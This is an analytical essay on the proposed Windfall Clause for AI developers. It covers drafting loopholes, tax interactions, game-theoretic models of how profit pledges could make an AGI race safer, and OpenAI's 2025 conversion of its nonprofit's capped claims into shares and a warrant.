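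The company could set this up in advance with contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares if a stated event occurs. The charity would hold the bonds from the start, and they would convert only if the company earned a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer non-voting shares, because a conversion that gave the charity control of the company would create legal complications.

A company could also cap the total dividends each share can ever receive and donate whatever its holder would have received beyond that. This resembles OpenAI's return cap, but it applies to shares that people can buy and sell, so someone who bought a share late, at a high price, might not recover the purchase price before the share reached the cap. The cap would have to cover share buybacks as well as dividends, because some companies pay their shareholders mostly through buybacks, which give money to the holders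 who sell and leave the others with a larger fraction of the company. In the six months to July 2026, NVIDIA paid $6.3 billion in dividends and spent $39.0 billion on buybacks.

### Thresholds that may be too high

Some critics expect that no company will ever earn enough to owe a large amount. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause is meant for an unlikely situation and that other policies should deal with other situations. They add that drafters can adjust the thresholds.

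NVIDIA's growth weakens this objection for the first threshold and slightly for the others. O'Keefe and colleagues found it hard to imagine profits above 10 percent of GWP, because even with an "unusually high" profit margin of 20 percent, a company's revenue would have to equal half of GWP. NVIDIA's operating margin over the past four quarters was about 66 percent. A company with that margin would need revenue of only about 15 percent of GWP, though that is still some $18 trillion, or 50 times NVIDIA's sales.

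But AGI could do great harm to workers without making any company profitable enough to owe a large donation. If a dozen competing developers each earned 0.9 percent of gross world product (GWP), they would together earn almost 11 percent of GWP but donate less than 0.1 percent of GWP. A single company with the same total profit would donate about 2.2 percent of GWP. The clause insures against concentrated profits, so it offers little help if AI's owners as a group become much richer while no single company dominates.

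### Moving profits to affiliates

A company with profits of 2 percent of gross world product (GWP) owes 0.209 percent of GWP. If it could divide the profit equally between two subsidiaries and calculate each payment separately, it would owe 0.018 percent, and with twenty subsidiaries it would owe nothing.

A pledge can cover profits held in subsidiaries if it binds the parent company and counts the profits of everything the parent controls. Companies already combine their majority-owned subsidiaries in their published accounts, so whoever distributes the money would not have to reconstruct the figures. The clause could count a subsidiary's profit wherever it arose, including profits left abroad, as many American companies once did to postpone tax. A company might still place its best technology in a joint venture and own slightly less than half of it, so the contract would also need a rule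 for partly owned affiliates.

A company might instead sell its technology to a buyer that had not signed the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit. Suppose the technology will earn $3 trillion, of which the distributor would receive $2 trillion and the shareholders $1 trillion. A sale for $1.5 trillion would leave the shareholders with less than $1 trillion, because the distributor would take its share of the sale price too. The shareholders should therefore refuse anything below $3 trillion, and at that price the distributor would still receive its $2 trillion.

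The brackets strengthen this argument, because a sale puts many years of profit into one year. With GWP at $120 trillion, a company that earned $1.2 trillion a year for ten years would owe a total of $108 billion. If it sold the business for $12 trillion, it would owe about $2.2 trillion. But a company can also spin off a business by giving its shareholders shares in the new company, and then there is no sale price to count. To prevent companies from avoiding the pledge this way, the contract would have to bind any company that took over the technology.

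### Hiding profits by spending them

A company could also reduce its profit by spending more. Shareholders would lose from pure waste, because $1 billion of useless spending in the 20 percent bracket reduces the pledged payment by only $200 million and costs them the other $800 million. Spending that benefits the people in charge is a greater danger. Managers might pay themselves more, or an investor that also supplies the company might overcharge it, as under a return cap.

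Honest reinvestment in research can delay any payment based on profit, but if the research succeeds, later profits should be larger and the distributor will receive its share then.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede in the shorter version of the proposal that careful drafting would solve only part of the problem, and that a company might refuse to pay. The remedies for refusal lie in enforcement rather than in the formula.

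### Effects on investment

The pledge lowers the reward for success, so it could discourage a company from funding research or investors from funding the company. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that windfall profits are so unlikely that they make up very little of a company's expected value. They also think a modest loss of innovation might be acceptable, since an AI developer doesn't bear all the harm its products cause and has benefited from publicly funded research and education.

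The first reply was more convincing in 2020, before AI developers' valuations depended on very large earnings. The better reply is that the rates are moderate. A company that earns 2 percent of GWP still keeps about 90 percent of its profit before tax. Some studies have found that higher corporate taxes reduce investment, but economists disagree about how much, and the effect of these pledges on investment is similarly uncertain.

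The illustrative formula could deter investment more than its rates suggest because it treats each year separately. Suppose a developer spends $100 billion on research in a year when it makes a loss, and the research later brings in $115 billion in a year when the company is in the 20 percent bracket. The company owes $23 billion on that income and keeps $92 billion, which is $8 billion less than it spent. If the contract let the company subtract earlier losses, it would owe 20 percent of the $15 billion gain, or $3 billion. This is probably the most important correction, since AI developers lose money for years before they can hope for a windfall, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate their losses.

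To keep investors from favouring rivals that haven't signed, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares and letting the company sell new preferred shares that carry a claim on windfall profits ahead of the distributor's. New investors would then lose little to the pledge. But a company that raises money every year could keep putting new investors ahead of the distributor until very little was left for it, so the contract would need to limit how much those investors could claim first.

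### Taxes instead of pledges

Governments could tax windfall profits instead. Voters can influence how a government spends its revenue, and companies must pay a tax whether or not they agreed to it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept these advantages and say that the clause should not prevent a tax.

They see two main advantages in the clause. A single willing company can start it, whereas a tax needs a political majority, and a distributor can spend the money in any country. A national tax on an American AI developer would mostly benefit Americans, even if the developer's products put people out of work in India or Kenya. Spending in poorer countries can also do more good per dollar. These are good reasons for a pledge where no suitable tax exists, but they don't show that a pledge is better than a well-designed international tax.

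Some commentators object to taxing company profits because many shareholders aren't rich. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that their clause has the same flaw, but argue that it is easier to get promises from a few companies than from everyone who might become rich by owning them.

A company that makes a pledge might also owe tax on the same profits. If it pays 21 percent tax and can deduct its donations, it keeps about 63 cents of an extra dollar in the 20 percent bracket and 39.5 cents in the 50 percent bracket. If it can't deduct them, it keeps 59 and 29 cents. American law limits a company's deduction for charitable gifts to 10 percent of its taxable income, and the pledge formula requires donations above that limit once profits pass about 1.9 percent of gross world product.

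O'Keefe and colleagues would let a fair global tax replace the pledge, so that the two together don't burden a company excessively. They doubt that drafters could define such a tax in advance, so they suggest that an independent body decide later whether a tax qualifies. This would create one of the same problems as the AGI clause, since a panel's judgment could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the company.

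### Precedents and signatories

Companies have promised parts of their profits to charity before, on a smaller scale. In the 1960s and 1970s, leading American companies formed an informal "5 percent club" and gave away 5 percent of their pre-tax earnings. Before listing its shares in 2004, Google announced that it would contribute about 1 percent of its equity and profits to a foundation, and it did so the following year.

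Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium while the atomic bomb was being developed. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits. Since the company had promised nothing in advance, it could choose both the amount and the recipient.

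No company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause in the years just after it was proposed. In May 2025 the EA Forum entry still described the clause as a "proposed mechanism" and named no signatory. It is less certain that none has signed more recently, because a private company could sign without announcing it. OpenAI, the developer with the closest ties to the proposal, chose a different arrangement in October 2025. Its Foundation's claim on future gains consists of shares and a warrant, with no payment tied to world output.

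## Why competing companies might sign such a pledge early

One argument for signing a Windfall Clause early is that it costs little. A pledge could also make a race to AGI safer. If every developer has promised to give away part of the profits from winning, each has less to lose by coming second and less reason to cut corners on safety.

### The expected cost

In their Future of Humanity Institute report, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what the pledge would cost a company that signed in 2019. They use their example of a company that earns $5 trillion a year from 2060 and owes $488.12 billion of it. For simplicity, they assume that it owes the same amount every year forever. They discount future payments at 10 percent a year, roughly what internet software companies pay for capital, by multiplying each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay:

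cost in 2019 = $488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 = $64.9 billion

The power of 41 covers the years from 2019 to 2060, and dividing by 0.1 adds up the endless series of payments. The estimate then assumes, "optimistically", that the company has a 1 percent chance of earning such profits, which reduces the expected cost to $649 million. (Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the more usual way to discount at 10 percent, would give about $1.1 billion.) The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million, or $414 million in the 2010 dollars of the estimate. The expected cost of signing would therefore be about one and a half times what Gilead gave that year.

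The result depends heavily on the two assumptions about when the windfall comes and how likely it is.

| Chance of the windfall | Years until the first payment | Expected cost at signing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 41 | $0.65 billion |
| 20 percent | 41 | $13 billion |
| 1 percent | 5 | $29 billion |
| 20 percent | 5 | $576 billion |

In every row, the pledge costs about 10 percent of the company's expected windfall profits, but the share of the company's value that comes from those profits varies widely. Suppose its ordinary business is worth $500 billion. On the 2019 assumptions, the windfall adds less than $7 billion, and the pledge takes about 0.1 percent of the total. With a 20 percent chance of the windfall and payments starting in five years, the windfall adds $5.9 trillion and the pledge takes 9 percent. Shareholders might not notice a 0.1 percent loss, but they would probably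 fight a 9 percent loss.

Investors don't seem to expect a windfall as large as the one in the last row. A valuation of $1.25 trillion implies that OpenAI has at most a 4 percent chance of such a windfall in five years, even if it had no other source of value. At that probability, the pledge would cost about $122 billion, ignoring inflation since 2010. That is still nearly 190 times the original estimate, so the argument that signing costs almost nothing no longer holds for a leading developer.

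### What a company gains by signing

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain goodwill, particularly among the researchers it wants to hire. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one. Governments might also be slower to seize or heavily tax a company that had promised to share its profits, and countries expecting donations might object if the company's home government nationalised it. These benefits begin when the company signs, but it owes large payments only after a windfall.

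None of this evidence comes from windfall pledges, and a company can build a good reputation in cheaper ways. Directors are also supposed to avoid promises that would cost shareholders a great deal, so O'Keefe and colleagues reason that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. The companies most willing to sign may therefore be the least likely to pay.

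### A model of the race

Goodwill is a weak reason to give up hundreds of billions of dollars, but a company might also sign to make its rivals more careful. Bova, Müller and Harack study this possibility in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They start from a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which companies race to build a transformative AI system, and add a pledge. The model has five main quantities:

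- Capability is how quickly a company could build the system if it took no precautions.
- Safety, *s*, is the chance that the winner's system avoids a disaster, from 0 to 1. A company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so every precaution costs speed.
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a company dislikes a rival's victory. At 0 it likes the rival's victory as much as its own, and at 1 it finds it as bad as a disaster.
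- The pledged share, τ, is the fraction of the prize that the winner donates.
- Donation enmity, *d*, measures how much a company dislikes seeing the prize go to the chosen causes. At 0 a donated dollar is as good as a dollar kept, and at 1 it is worth nothing.

A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning safely without a pledge is worth 1. The payoffs are

winner's payoff = (1 − τ*d*) × *s*

loser's payoff = [(1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*)] × *s*

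where *s* is the winner's safety in both cases.

When the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose it is ahead by Δ. The company in second place can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Without a pledge, overtaking is worth *s* − Δ to that company, and losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader can raise its safety until the two are equal, which happens at

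*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, or 1 if that is lower

A pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so overtaking becomes less attractive and the leader can afford more safety:

*s* = Δ(1 − τ*d*) ÷ [*e*(1 − τ)], or 1 if that is lower

With a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.8 and no pledge, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. The rival could overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety to 0.05, which would be worth no more to the rival than losing. The table shows the outcomes for pledges of different sizes if donation enmity is 0.2.

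| Pledged share | Winner's safety | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10 percent | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 50 percent | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| 79 percent | 1 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With a 50 percent pledge, the winner gives away half of the prize but is still better off, because it is much more likely to have a prize at all. The winner does best at 79 percent, the smallest pledge that removes the risk of disaster. A larger pledge gives away more without adding safety.

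The pledge in the 10 percent row is close to what the illustrative windfall function would require from a company with profits of 2 percent of gross world product, and it reduces the chance of disaster by only about two percentage points. Under that function, a company never owes as much as half of its profit, so the large safety gains in the model come from pledges much bigger than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched.

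### When signing pays

Companies that sign early don't yet know who will lead. Bova and colleagues begin with two companies whose enmity is 0.5 and whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Both gain from pledging the whole prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4.

They find that signing is more often in a company's interest as the competition becomes more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, the limit on donation enmity rises to about 0.67 under the same equations. That is above the companies' enmity towards each other, so they would sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than the chosen causes received it. With more competitors, the leading company is usually less far ahead, which reduces safety. Each company is also less likely to win, so it gives up little by signing, and it gains a lot if the pledge prevents a disaster. Stronger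 enmity between companies has a similar effect, as does a technology for which safety slows development more.

Companies could also wait until everyone's capabilities were public, then choose the smallest pledge that would keep the leader from taking any risk. This is often easier to accept than a promise of the whole prize. If the leader would otherwise take some risk, a pledge that benefits everyone exists whenever donation enmity is 0.5 or less. Bova and colleagues infer that companies that signed early would rarely want to leave after learning their positions, although the leader might ask for a weaker pledge.

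A leader that is far ahead is the exception. If its lead is at least as large as its rivals' enmity, it can be fully safe and still win, so the pledge only costs it money. This happens about 56 percent of the time in the two-company case above, so "rarely" is too optimistic for anyone who cares mainly about the donations. The public may then lose the donations without facing a greater risk of disaster. But a company that far ahead is also the most likely to earn the enormous profits that a Windfall Clause is meant to share.

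### Signing only if everyone signs

A company that stays outside the pledge can still benefit if the others become more careful, and if it wins, it keeps the whole prize. Bova and colleagues propose addressing this with an assurance contract, which takes effect only once enough parties have joined. In their version, the pledge binds nobody until every competitor has signed, so a company risks nothing by signing first. It can compare a race in which everyone has pledged with one in which nobody has.

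If the pledge takes effect only when every competitor has signed, each one has a veto. A small developer with little chance of winning could demand payment for its signature, and a leader that felt safe could refuse to sign. The pledge must also define who counts as a competitor, because a new company might enter the race after the others had signed. If the pledge lapsed whenever that happened, a signatory that wanted to escape could encourage a new entrant. But if it stayed in force, the signatories would face a rival that wasn't bound by it, which they had tried to avoid. The pledge could instead take effect when companies with, say, 90 percent of the leading developers' computing power had signed, but some developers could then remain outside it.

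*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which competitors Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development. Companies would find it much harder to promise part of a windfall, and an effective pledge would also need signatures from developers outside the United States.

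Agreements between competitors can also draw antitrust scrutiny. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has acknowledged that joint charitable efforts can benefit society without harming competition. An agreement meant to make companies race less would be harder to defend on those grounds, because it would deliberately weaken a form of competition.

### If companies don't care about the donations

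The results above depend on what the losers think of the charity. Suppose donation enmity in the worked example is 0.9 instead of 0.2. A 50 percent pledge then raises safety only from 0.25 to 0.275, while the winner's payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and the loser's from 0.05 to 0.04. At a donation enmity of 1, the pledge has no effect on safety, however large it is.

This happens partly because, in the model, everything a loser values after a rival's victory comes from the prize, either the part the rival keeps or the part it donates. If the loser sees no value in the donation, it considers the winner giving everything away as bad as a disaster. A real company would consider a disaster worse, because it would usually have other business to protect and its staff would want to stay alive.

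In Gan's model, three AI developers, each with something to lose besides a commercial prize, choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. Faster research improves a company's chance of winning the prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three businesses. The prize accounts for half of the total value at stake, and a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against each rival by 2.5. In the main scenario, the companies spend half of their computing power on research and take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes, rather than estimates, both the 18 months and the scenario's 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

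If arriving early mattered half as much, the companies would spend only 8 percent of their computing power on research, the period would last 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent. If it didn't matter at all, the chance would be 12 percent. Gan doesn't include a windfall pledge, but under the same formula, donating two-thirds of the prize would have the same effect as halving the importance of arriving early, even if no company placed any value on the donations.

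Giving money to the loser would work better than giving it to charity. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals that must decide when to deploy AGI. Suppose that deployment costs $100 billion and has an 80 percent chance of going well, and that failure would cost each rival $1 trillion. If the winner takes everything, each rival wants to deploy first once the prize is worth $125 billion. Counting the losses to both, it would be better to wait until the prize was worth $625 billion. Tan's formula for the share that the loser must receive to remove this difference is

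*S*\* = (1 − π)*D* ÷ [*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*]

where π is the chance of success, *D* the cost of failure to each rival and *I* the cost of deployment. In this example the share is 40 percent. It approaches half as the possible disaster grows, and under an equal split neither rival has any reason to deploy first.

Tan presents this as a use of the Windfall Clause, but under the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues the money goes to charity, not to the rival. Each dollar the winner pays the loser reduces the advantage of winning by two dollars, because the winner gives up one and the loser gains one. If the winner donates the dollar instead, and neither company values the donation, the advantage falls by only one dollar. In the example, the winner would have to pledge 80 percent of the prize to charity to have the same effect as pledging 40 percent to the rival.

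A pledge designed only to slow the race would pay competitors, which a pledge designed only to help the public would not do. These two goals conflict less if the companies care about the chosen charity, because a donation then gives a company that loses the race something it wants.

### Managers who choose the charity

Rivals may disagree strongly about which causes deserve the money. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the winning company's managers would in practice control the donations. Without a pledge, a chief executive who owns 10 percent of a company can spend 10 percent of the profits. If the company donates half of them, the executive's own portion falls to 5 percent, but the executive may also direct the donated 50 percent towards favoured causes. Someone who is already rich and has strong political views might prefer that, and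 would then have more reason to win the race.

A pledge would also give executives more to fear from losing. Many own shares in competing companies through ordinary investment funds, so they recover a little if a rival wins. A pledge reduces what those shares earn and may give control of the money to someone whose politics they detest.

The race model leaves this out because it uses one measure of donation enmity for everyone. Suppose instead that a winner values its own donations as much as money it keeps, while a loser finds the winner's donations 90 percent as bad as a disaster. In the worked example, a 50 percent pledge would then reduce safety from 0.25 to about 0.24 instead of raising it to 0.45. With these assumptions, the pledge makes the race more dangerous whenever losers dislike the winner's causes more than they dislike the winner keeping the money.

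Larks suggests that all the companies name the same recipients in advance. The options include the US government, the United Nations, and everyone in the world through equal cash payments, though Larks finds none of them ideal. Paying the investors in all AGI companies might also reduce the incentive to race, but Larks thinks it would probably break antitrust law.

One commenter replied that the chief executive would not spend the money, because the 2020 report's sketches give it to trusts outside the developer's control. Larks answered that no company was known to have set up such a trust with binding terms, and that managers would greatly influence its design. Both points are fair. The objection applies to a pledge that doesn't specify the recipient, but it is much weaker if the contract names an independent recipient that rivals can accept.

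### Shared disasters, secrecy and trust

The race model also assumes that a disaster hurts every company equally. If the company responsible suffered most of the harm, it would have its own reason to be careful, and a pledge would add less. Tan reaches a bleaker result for shared disasters, finding that the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't delay deployment. A company that waits suffers just as much if its rival's system fails, so the harm doesn't affect its choice between leading and following. Tan proposes adding a penalty that only a company that deploys an unsafe system would pay, with the money set aside beforehand.

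In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that a shared danger can restrain companies without a pledge. Their two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time and respond to each other, whereas Tan's rivals make a single irreversible decision, each expecting the other to deploy if it doesn't. When the risk is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by departing from it. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable. A pledge would probably help most in this middle range, where a modest change in incentives might help the firms settle on restraint.

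Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its progress until it deploys a system can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress openness about internal capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information often makes a race more dangerous, but the two results apply to different situations. In a single contest, a company that learns its rival is close may cut back on safety to stay ahead. When both companies can keep responding, openness lets each punish the other for speeding up. Late signing also depends on openness, since companies can't find the smallest sufficient pledge without knowing how large the lead is.

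A pledge also changes the race only to the extent that rivals believe the winner will pay. If they see an even chance of it breaking its promise, whether or not a court would enforce it, a 50 percent pledge has the same effect as a 25 percent pledge they fully trust, and safety in the worked example rises to 0.32 instead of 0.45.

In all of these models, companies calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests how people behave in a simplified race. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. This supports the idea of reducing the loss from finishing second, although the experiment did not test a pledge and its participants were not running AI companies.

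## Company shares and warrants held by a charity

A pledge helps the public only if the company later pays. A charity that already owns part of the company doesn't depend on a later payment, because its shares gain value along with other shareholders'. OpenAI chose this arrangement in October 2025, when it replaced its capped returns with ordinary stock. The OpenAI Foundation received 26 percent of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and staff and other investors received the remaining 47 percent.

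The Foundation's shares gain value when OpenAI's share price rises, whether or not anyone thinks the company has built AGI. But the Foundation gets only a proportional part of the gain, whereas under the caps on investors' returns, nearly all of an enormous profit would have gone to the nonprofit. The Foundation's warrant, its right to obtain more shares later, makes up for some of that loss.

### How the warrant works

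The warrant pays only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in about October 2040. That requires average compound growth of about 16.6 percent a year. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive more shares the further the price is above a set level when the warrant expires.

This description fits a common kind of warrant whose holder pays no cash and takes the gain in shares. If the warrant covers *N* shares, the set price is *K* and the final price is *P*, the holder receives

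new shares = *N* × (1 − *K* ÷ *P*), or none if *P* is below *K*

If *K* is ten times the October 2025 price, the Foundation gets nothing from a tenfold rise, half of *N* from a 20-fold rise, and three-quarters of *N* from a 40-fold rise.

OpenAI has not published *N*, as Transformer pointed out when the company announced the deal. OpenAI also hasn't published the exact set price or said whether the Foundation must pay for the shares, whether one day's price decides the outcome, or what happens if OpenAI merges with another company before 2040. If the share price rises 30-fold by 2030 and then collapses, the Foundation may receive nothing from the warrant.

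The treatment of dividends is another gap. A company worth $6 trillion that paid out $1.5 trillion shortly before the expiry date would be worth about $4.5 trillion afterwards, and its share price could fall below the set level. Warrants often include rules for adjusting the price and the number of shares after such events. AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025), which the chipmaker granted to OpenAI in the same month, covers 160 million shares at one cent each and provides for adjusting both the number and the price.

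One report about the Foundation's warrant is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Garrison Lovely's article in Obsolete, quotes The Information as reporting that the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" if OpenAI reached a $5 trillion valuation. That is ten times what OpenAI was worth in October 2025, so on OpenAI's account the warrant would pay little or nothing. Perhaps The Information's source had a much higher valuation in mind. Or the Foundation may be able to buy shares cheaply once the price passes the tenfold mark, in which case a tiny difference in the final price could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the Foundation.

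The warrant's size can be roughly estimated from the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which lists its rights to OpenAI shares at about $26.8 billion. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) describes these rights as warrants. The Black–Scholes formula, a standard method of pricing such rights, gives a higher value when the share price swings more widely. With a set price of ten times the October 2025 price, an interest rate of 4 percent and yearly swings of 80 percent, the listed value implies that *N* equals about 7 percent of OpenAI's existing shares. With swings of 40 percent, it implies about 23 percent. OpenAI's accountants may have used quite different assumptions, so these figures show only that the warrant could be substantial.

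Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's accounts include a $41.55 billion loss for 2025 from changes in the value of convertible interests and a warrant liability. The figure combines different instruments, so it can't be used to work out the value of the Foundation's warrant.

### Caps and shares compared

Let *C* be the most that all the capped investors could ever receive, and *V* the total value that OpenAI eventually provides to its owners. The nonprofit would receive

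under the caps: *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is below *C*

with 26 percent of the shares: 0.26 × *V*

The two are equal when *V* = *C* ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times *C*. Above that point the nonprofit would do better with the caps.

*C* is uncertain because OpenAI never published all its investors' caps. Mowshowitz cites Matt Levine's estimate of $272 billion, which puts the crossover at $368 billion, but thinks it was too low even when Levine made it. *C* also depends on which caps the reported 20 percent yearly increase applied to. If it applied only to the $60 billion cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment, *C* would grow from $272 billion to about $1.1 trillion after 15 increases. If it applied to every investor's cap, *C* would reach $4.2 trillion and the crossover $5.7 trillion, more than 11 times what OpenAI was worth in October 2025. In that case, the nonprofit would have given up much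 less by accepting shares.

Suppose *C* is $1 trillion. If OpenAI is worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $9 trillion under the caps but $2.6 trillion from its shares. The table adds the warrant, using the two sizes estimated above. It assumes that OpenAI issues no other shares, so a tenfold share price means the company is worth $5 trillion.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit under the caps | 26 percent of shares | Shares and a 7 percent warrant | Shares and a 23 percent warrant |
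| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion | $0.26 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8.0 trillion | $9.3 trillion | $11.6 trillion |

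At $10 trillion, the warrant reduces the $6.4 trillion gap by $0.2 trillion to $0.7 trillion. Part of the warrant's gain comes out of the Foundation's existing stake, because the new shares dilute the 26 percent it already owns.

A warrant with this set price could not close the gap, however many shares it covered. It pays only on value above $5 trillion, so the other shareholders keep their 74 percent of the first $5 trillion, or $3.7 trillion. That leaves the Foundation at most $6.3 trillion of the $10 trillion. To match the caps, OpenAI would have had to set a much lower price and grant a very large number of shares.

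### The case for having money sooner

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) presented the new structure as a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit had begun 2025 with only about $14 million, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

How much the earlier money is worth depends on how urgently the charity needs it. Suppose the capped claims total $1 trillion and OpenAI pays its owners $100 billion every year indefinitely. If investors collect everything first, the nonprofit waits ten years and then receives $100 billion a year. With 26 percent of the shares, it receives $26 billion a year from the beginning. The two arrangements are equally valuable to a charity that discounts future money at a yearly rate *r* for which

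1 ÷ (1 + *r*)¹⁰ = 0.26

which gives a rate of about 14.4 percent. That is a high rate for an ordinary charity with a long-term purpose. It might be reasonable for one that hopes to influence how AGI arrives. In an interview that Not For Private Gain (2026) cites, Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, money that arrived in the late 2030s could still help people who had lost their jobs, but it would be too late to pay for research on making the first such systems safe.

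Until OpenAI pays dividends, however, the Foundation has to sell shares or borrow against them to raise much money, and each share it sells reduces its claim on later gains. Suppose its holding is worth $200 billion and the share price rises tenfold over 15 years. If it sells nothing, it ends with $2 trillion. If it sells 5 percent of its remaining shares at the start of each year, it has about $338 billion to spend and ends with shares worth about $927 billion. Selling that much might also push down the price and would be harder before OpenAI lists on a stock market.

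### Whether 26 percent was enough

Mowshowitz calls the restructuring potentially the largest theft in human history and estimates that it moved more than $250 billion from the nonprofit to investors, and plausibly more than $500 billion. The simple formula gives a smaller loss of $98 billion. If OpenAI was certain to be worth $500 billion and the caps totalled $272 billion, the nonprofit's claim was worth $228 billion, or 46 percent of the company, and it accepted 26 percent.

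But OpenAI's future was very uncertain, which makes a capped claim less valuable. Suppose the company had an even chance of being worth $1 trillion or nothing, an average of $500 billion. The investors would collect their $272 billion only half the time, so their claims would be worth $136 billion and the nonprofit's $364 billion. If the company instead had a one-in-ten chance of being worth $5 trillion and was otherwise worth nothing, the nonprofit's claim would be worth $473 billion, and it would lose $343 billion by exchanging that claim for $130 billion of shares. Mowshowitz's lower estimate is therefore reasonable if OpenAI's value came from a small chance of enormous success. The higher estimate requires a higher valuation, such as the $1 trillion at which OpenAI was reportedly hoping to list.

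These calculations leave out the warrant and depend heavily on *C*. They also treat a dollar in a world with AGI as equal to a dollar today. A charity could reasonably prefer a moderate sum in many possible futures to an immense sum in a few, because it would fund its best projects first and the second trillion dollars would probably do less good than the first. This is a reason to accept some loss in exchange for certainty, but it doesn't determine how much.

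According to Obsolete, Mowshowitz also argues that control of OpenAI alone was worth 20 to 40 percent of the company. This part of the argument is weaker because the Foundation still appoints the Group's directors, so it did not sell all its control.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group quoted by both Mowshowitz and Lovely, argued that few nonprofits have ever served the public so badly in financial terms. It was comparing the Foundation's shares with what the nonprofit gave up to get them, which was a right to most of OpenAI's future profits. The shares were a very large gain compared with the money the nonprofit had in the bank in January 2025, but the Midas Project's comparison is a fairer way to judge the exchange because it counts what the nonprofit gave up.

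Lovely emphasises the extreme case in which OpenAI becomes worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that under the old caps, but with 27 percent of the shares it would receive about $8.3 trillion before later dilution. In May 2025, Lovely predicted that the nonprofit would get only tens of billions of dollars in compensation, and attributes the higher figure of $130 billion to the rise in OpenAI's valuation.

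Mowshowitz argues that even if OpenAI needed more capital, it could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps on earlier investors' returns. He doubts that those who had invested at valuations below $200 billion would have demanded refunds from a company worth $500 billion. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago whom Lovely quotes, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment did little to limit fundraising.

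OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance. That is a reason to change how the company was run, but the Foundation kept control. A more convincing explanation for what the nonprofit gave up is that Microsoft could block the restructuring and had no reason to approve one that left its own returns capped. If so, the nonprofit made some of its concessions to get Microsoft's consent.

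### The stake after later funding rounds

The Foundation's percentage has fallen since October 2025 because OpenAI has sold new shares. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the first $110 billion of the round that took the company's valuation from $730 billion to $852 billion. If the Foundation held 26 percent before that round and bought no shares in it, it held 26 × 730/852, or 22.3 percent, afterwards. The $11 billion round in November reduces this to about 22.1 percent.

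| Date | Valuation of OpenAI | Foundation's percentage | Value of its shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26 percent | $130 billion |
| After the round completed in March 2026 | $852 billion | about 22.3 percent | $190 billion |
| After the November 2026 round | $1.25 trillion | about 22.1 percent | $276 billion |

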